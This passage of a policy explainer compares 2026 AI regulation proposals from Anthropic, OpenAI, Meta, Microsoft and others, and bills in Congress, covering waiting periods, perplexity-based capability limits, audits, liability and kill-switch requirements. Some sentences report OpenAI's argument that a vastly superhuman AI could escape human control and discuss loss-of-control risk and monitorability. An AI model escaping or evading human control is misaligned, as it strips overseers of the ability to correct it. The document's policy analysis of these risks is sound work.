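5. If a model's abilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, the authorities could block its training or use.

Under Amodei's plan, federal law would set a minimum, and states could pass stricter rules. Companies would remain liable for harm under tort law even if they obeyed every new rule, whereas Dean Ball's plan would protect certified developers from some lawsuits. Amodei's plan would keep companies careful about dangers the rules don't cover, but it would give them less reason to welcome the rules.

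He argues for a law because a single company that abandons its voluntary commitments can put the public at risk. Anthropic's withdrawal of its own pause pledge in February supports his argument.

The waiting period is the most original of the five ideas. Amodei wrote that it would act as a "control rod", the device that slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose a company takes six months to build a new model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The following models take three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on. These times never add up to more than 12 months, so in theory the company could build any number of models within a year. With a 90-day wait before each new model can help build the next, it could build only about four a year, however capable they became. With a 60-day wait it could build about six, and with the 14 days that Anthropic now observes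 about 26. (The company could carry on working with its older models during the wait, so the real effect would be smaller.)

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety non-profit CivAI, thinks the proposed waits would still allow progress that is too fast. He said nothing in the essay would stop AI from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). His concern has some basis, because a company that now takes six months between frontier models could still double or triple its pace under a limit of four to six a year. Regulators could lengthen the wait, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports, and the fifth principle could block a dangerous model even after its wait ended. The law would also have to define which models must wait. If it covered only much more capable ones, a company could avoid the rule by improving its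 models in small steps.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

The November essay asks for more than Anthropic had asked of Congress. In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that very large developers test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, and answer to an agency with the power to act on the results. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. They would face civil penalties for false statements. The White House accord has no such penalties. Anthropic also wanted a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that a developer could not choose the most lenient one, as websites could with privacy seals.

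A draft bill that Anthropic shared with a few congressional offices reached the press in October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, citing Politico, reports that the government could block a model only if it risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. The draft's procedure restricts the government more than these thresholds, which California's SB 53 also uses to define a catastrophic risk. An outside evaluator who thought such a disaster was about to happen would tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the release. No other federal agency could order a halt. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

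Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, a legal research organisation, called the November essay very good but said that Anthropic's lobbying contradicted it. He said the draft was the only federal bill the company had supported and contained none of the essay's sensible measures. He also said that everything about Anthropic's past lobbying was consistent with a company that wants to race with as little oversight as possible. That goes too far, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and opposed the 2025 attempt to ban state AI laws. But Bullock proposed a fair test, in which someone writes the strong bill that the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

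Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the bill did not include everything the company wanted, and that the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. He promised to make it clearer that states could still regulate evaluators and a company's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not also limit regulation. Mowshowitz replied that people normally ask for what they want first and compromise later, and that Anthropic therefore seemed content with a weak law. Politics may explain part of the difference between the draft and Amodei's principles, since Anthropic wrote the draft for a Republican Congress and Amodei published his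 principles after Democrats had won both houses.

As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic also states in its share prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Although lawyers write such sentences to protect a company from investors' lawsuits, and Anthropic did later delay its next model, the statement illustrates how little an essay commits a company to do.

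### OpenAI's state laws and capability limits

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. In its policy agenda, OpenAI proposes building up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, as the government's main testing body. Pielemeier and colleagues note that OpenAI does not say whether the center could stop a release.

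OpenAI executive Chris Lehane calls the company's approach to state laws "reverse federalism". States would first pass similar laws requiring a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits, and these laws would lead to a national standard. The federal government would handle national security and highly technical reviews, while states would lead on child safety, energy and education. In March 2025, OpenAI had instead asked the White House for relief from state laws. Attempts to override those laws have since failed, and a company that cannot prevent fifty state laws benefits if they are similar.

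OpenAI's most unusual proposal is to limit how capable models may become. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. In its 30 November post, OpenAI argued that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. It therefore said that limits on how much smarter than people AI may become should rise only as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit.

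OpenAI wants to base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of text prediction where lower is better. The company publishes the logarithm of perplexity, so a perplexity of 4 would become a score of about 1.39. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists what the company says it saw at different scores. The third column gives the probability each score implies for a typical next piece of text, assuming natural logarithms.

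| Model | Log-perplexity | Implied probability | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Not yet known |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in ability, and Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects AI-driven research to produce an avalanche of improvements as soon as 2027, so he wants companies to agree on a limit before then.

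Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte instead of perplexity because companies split text into pieces differently. If a model gives a six-letter word a probability of 1 in 64, predicting it takes 6 bits (2 multiplied by itself six times is 64), or 1 bit per letter, however many pieces the model splits the word into. OpenAI's test text comes from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check the scores. Microsoft, which reported a score of 0.819, could compare its MAI-2 model with OpenAI's only because OpenAI gave it access to that text and the two models split text the same way.

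Perplexity also misses improvements made after pretraining. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's published scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although its models had learned to reason at length. A limit based on perplexity alone would hardly have reflected that advance. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, as Mint's *Explained* reports, and OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Companies usually have a reason to make their models look good, but one close to a limit would have a reason to make its score look worse, so outside checks are more important than they are for an ordinary benchmark.

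Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI named no number for the first limit and did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. OpenAI wrote only that moving past the first limit should depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing. It relied on standards agreed among companies and gave governments no specific role. Without a penalty, the limits would not restrain a company that gains by racing regardless of what its rivals do.

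Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. He wants a law that ties training to capability but has not named a measure for it. OpenAI's measure could fill that gap, though OpenAI has not proposed a law to go with it. Anthropic had not published its own scores by then. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may make publishing them risky, since Anthropic had just listed its shares and was in a quiet period until 14 December.

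### Meta, Microsoft and the makers of open models

Zuckerberg is more worried about who will control powerful AI. In his August essay, *The Future Is for Everyone*, he called for a "balance of power that favors individuals" and wanted superintelligence to spread quickly instead of remaining with a few institutions. Under his plan, companies would give the government partly trained models and the help of technical staff during training, but would not wait for approval to release a model. He wrote that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead.

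Early access gives officials months to prepare for a model's release, for example by fixing software that the model could attack. But abilities can appear late in training, so a partly trained model may look safer than the finished one. The government would also have no power to act on what it found. Zuckerberg delayed Meta's Muse by several months, which he could defend by saying that Muse was not holding America's lead. Pielemeier and colleagues found no mention of outside audits in his essay, although a month later he signed the White House accord that promises them.

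Microsoft's most detailed plan dates from 2023. It would have a new regulator license both the most capable models and the data centres that train them. Developers would notify the government before large training runs, and operators of critical infrastructure would be able to switch off a misbehaving system. As written, the plan is stricter than any of the later proposals, because a model could not be sold without a licence. But Microsoft mostly sold OpenAI's models in 2023, so the plan is weak evidence of which rules Microsoft would accept for its own models. Its more recent contribution, Suleyman's support for OpenAI's publication of perplexity scores, is smaller.

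Elon Musk, whose company xAI also signed the accord, agreed with Amodei's September call to slow down, but Common Dreams considers xAI's proposals less detailed than Amodei's.

The chip maker Nvidia has concentrated on open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. In July it organised an open letter against limits on them, which the Trump administration had considered in response to Chinese models, as Masnick (2026) describes on the blog Techdirt. OpenAI and Google signed days after it came out, but Anthropic did not. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, so it has a direct interest in the spread of those models. Its concern also applies to the other proposals, because no one can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Any law that requires developers to be able to shut down their models could therefore in effect ban the most capable open ones.

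The table uses Amodei's November essay to update Pielemeier and colleagues' comparison. A dash means their summary of the company's main policy documents gives no position.

| | Who may block a release | Audits | Liability | State laws | International terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Government agencies or licensed testers | Assigned evaluators, others embedded in the company | Stays, even for companies that follow the rules | May be stricter than federal law | Treaty to slow recursive self-improvement; tighter chip controls |
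| OpenAI | Does not say | Every state law should require them | – | Lead to a national standard | – |
| Google | Nobody; developers certify themselves | Yearly, by established audit firms | – | No explicit position | – |
| Microsoft (2023) | A licensing regulator | Part of licensing | – | Criticises the current patchwork | – |
| Meta | Nobody | – | Zuckerberg calls it heavy already | – | Covers only work with the US government |

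### China and the White House

President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules, and in September he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies have asked for regulation before, as Facebook did in 2019, but on terms they could accept. Amodei's principles do not look ruinous for Anthropic either. Gupta cites a CNBC report that its shares rose about 9 per cent on the day Amodei published them, though one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

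The argument about China is stronger, because an American law would slow only American companies. Amodei wants the United States to protect its lead in other ways, by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off Chinese users' remote access to data centres, and acting against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. He argues that with a longer lead, American companies could be careful without falling behind.

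How cautious American companies can be depends on the size of their lead over China, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months. If each new generation of models delayed them by two to three months but did not delay their Chinese rivals, a six-month lead would be gone after two or three generations and a twelve-month lead after four to six. This overstates the loss, since work with older models would continue. But repeated delays would still use up a fixed lead, so Amodei's plan works in the long run only if export controls keep widening the lead or China slows down too. That is why Anthropic also suggests a treaty like the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Such a treaty would require China's agreement and a way for each side to check the other's training.

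Zuckerberg seems to think the lead is much smaller. If Amodei is right, a month's delay would use up 8 to 17 per cent of the lead.

### Small companies and the regulator's power

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, called Amodei's November essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, he argued that the leading companies would write the rules and keep everyone else out, since only they can afford large legal teams. Pielemeier and colleagues also list a post by the Canadian developer Cohere among competitors' objections.

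Anthropic answers that its proposed rules would cover only very large developers, identified by their revenue and spending. A start-up like Argil would therefore probably be exempt, as it is under SB 53. But a company trying to grow into a rival of the leading developers would become subject to the rules when it crossed the threshold, and by then its established rivals would have had years to shape the standards. Anthropic's proposal that evaluators be assigned would help such a newcomer, since no developer could choose a friendly one.

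Le Pogam also objected that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Anthropic has good reason to take this seriously, because the Trump administration tried to cut it off from government business after the company refused military terms. An agency that could block a model could use the same power against a company it disliked. The October draft dealt with this risk by requiring the Commerce Department to go to court, which critics found too restrictive. Court review protects developers from political abuse but slows the response to an emergency. A law could reduce this conflict by letting the department stop a release for a few days before a judge has to confirm the order.

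### Banning superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. A summary of the bill defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the American government. Sanders wants prison terms of up to 20 years, according to Tom's Hardware. He argued that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake instead of easing off the accelerator.

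The comparison works only if everyone knows where the cliff is. Current models already exceed most people at some tasks and fail at others, so a court would need a way to decide when a model as a whole matches human abilities. A criminal law would have to define that point especially clearly. Supporters can reply that the temporary pause avoids this problem, since it would stop advanced development without anyone having to decide whether a particular model is superintelligent.

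Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He also believes companies can build it safely. OpenAI accepts more of the reasoning behind the ban. It wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and Altman said society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to become. But OpenAI's limits could rise over time, while the ban would be permanent.

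Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, object to Amodei's plan for a different reason. They argue that judging models one by one will fail because nobody can reliably determine what a model might do in future, so dangerous work would continue "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to the second and fifth principles, which depend on tests. It is a weaker objection to the waiting period and the embedded evaluators, since a regulator can check whether a company waited without knowing how dangerous its model is.

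### Harms that already exist

Some critics say that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI does now. A law aimed at biological weapons and runaway AI agents would not help someone police wrongly arrest after a false face match. Lawmakers have limited time, and companies may find it easier to support rules about future disasters than rules about products they already sell.

The companies answer partly by leaving these harms to the states. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that federal law should be "surgical" in overriding state laws and leave alone matters such as child safety and consumer protection. OpenAI proposes that states lead on child safety. Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Google's plans cover a wider range of risks than Anthropic's.

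Whether this answer is adequate depends on what Congress lets the states do. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warned that Congress might require companies to disclose a few basic facts and bar states from requiring more. They also warned that Amodei's moderate tone could help such a law pass, even though he opposed the 2025 ban on state AI laws. His November proposal would leave states free to do more, but Anthropic's October draft would have taken away some of that freedom.

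### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several AI bills since July. The table draws on WLRN, Common Dreams and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

| Bill | Sponsors | Main provisions | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Licensed assessors; Commerce could suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July |
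| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Developers must be able to shut their systems down | Introduced in July |
| Senate draft | Senate negotiators | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models; override of state laws | In negotiation in September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | Announced in September |
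| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Permanent ban on superintelligence; temporary pause | Announced in September |

The Frontier Act is closest to what Amodei asks for, and its six sponsors introduced it two months before he called for a slowdown. It is tougher than Anthropic's October draft because it would let the commerce secretary restrict a company without first persuading a judge. The Senate draft would combine a strong federal power to block models with a broad override of state laws, and Anthropic wants to keep the two apart.

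Two more Democratic proposals followed in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A House Democrat drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks.

Congress had passed none of these by early December. Any bills not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced, this time under Democratic majorities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that some lawmakers also want a dedicated Senate committee for AI policy. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Trump can also veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding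 a veto takes two thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as an opening for a light law that both Democrats and the president could accept.
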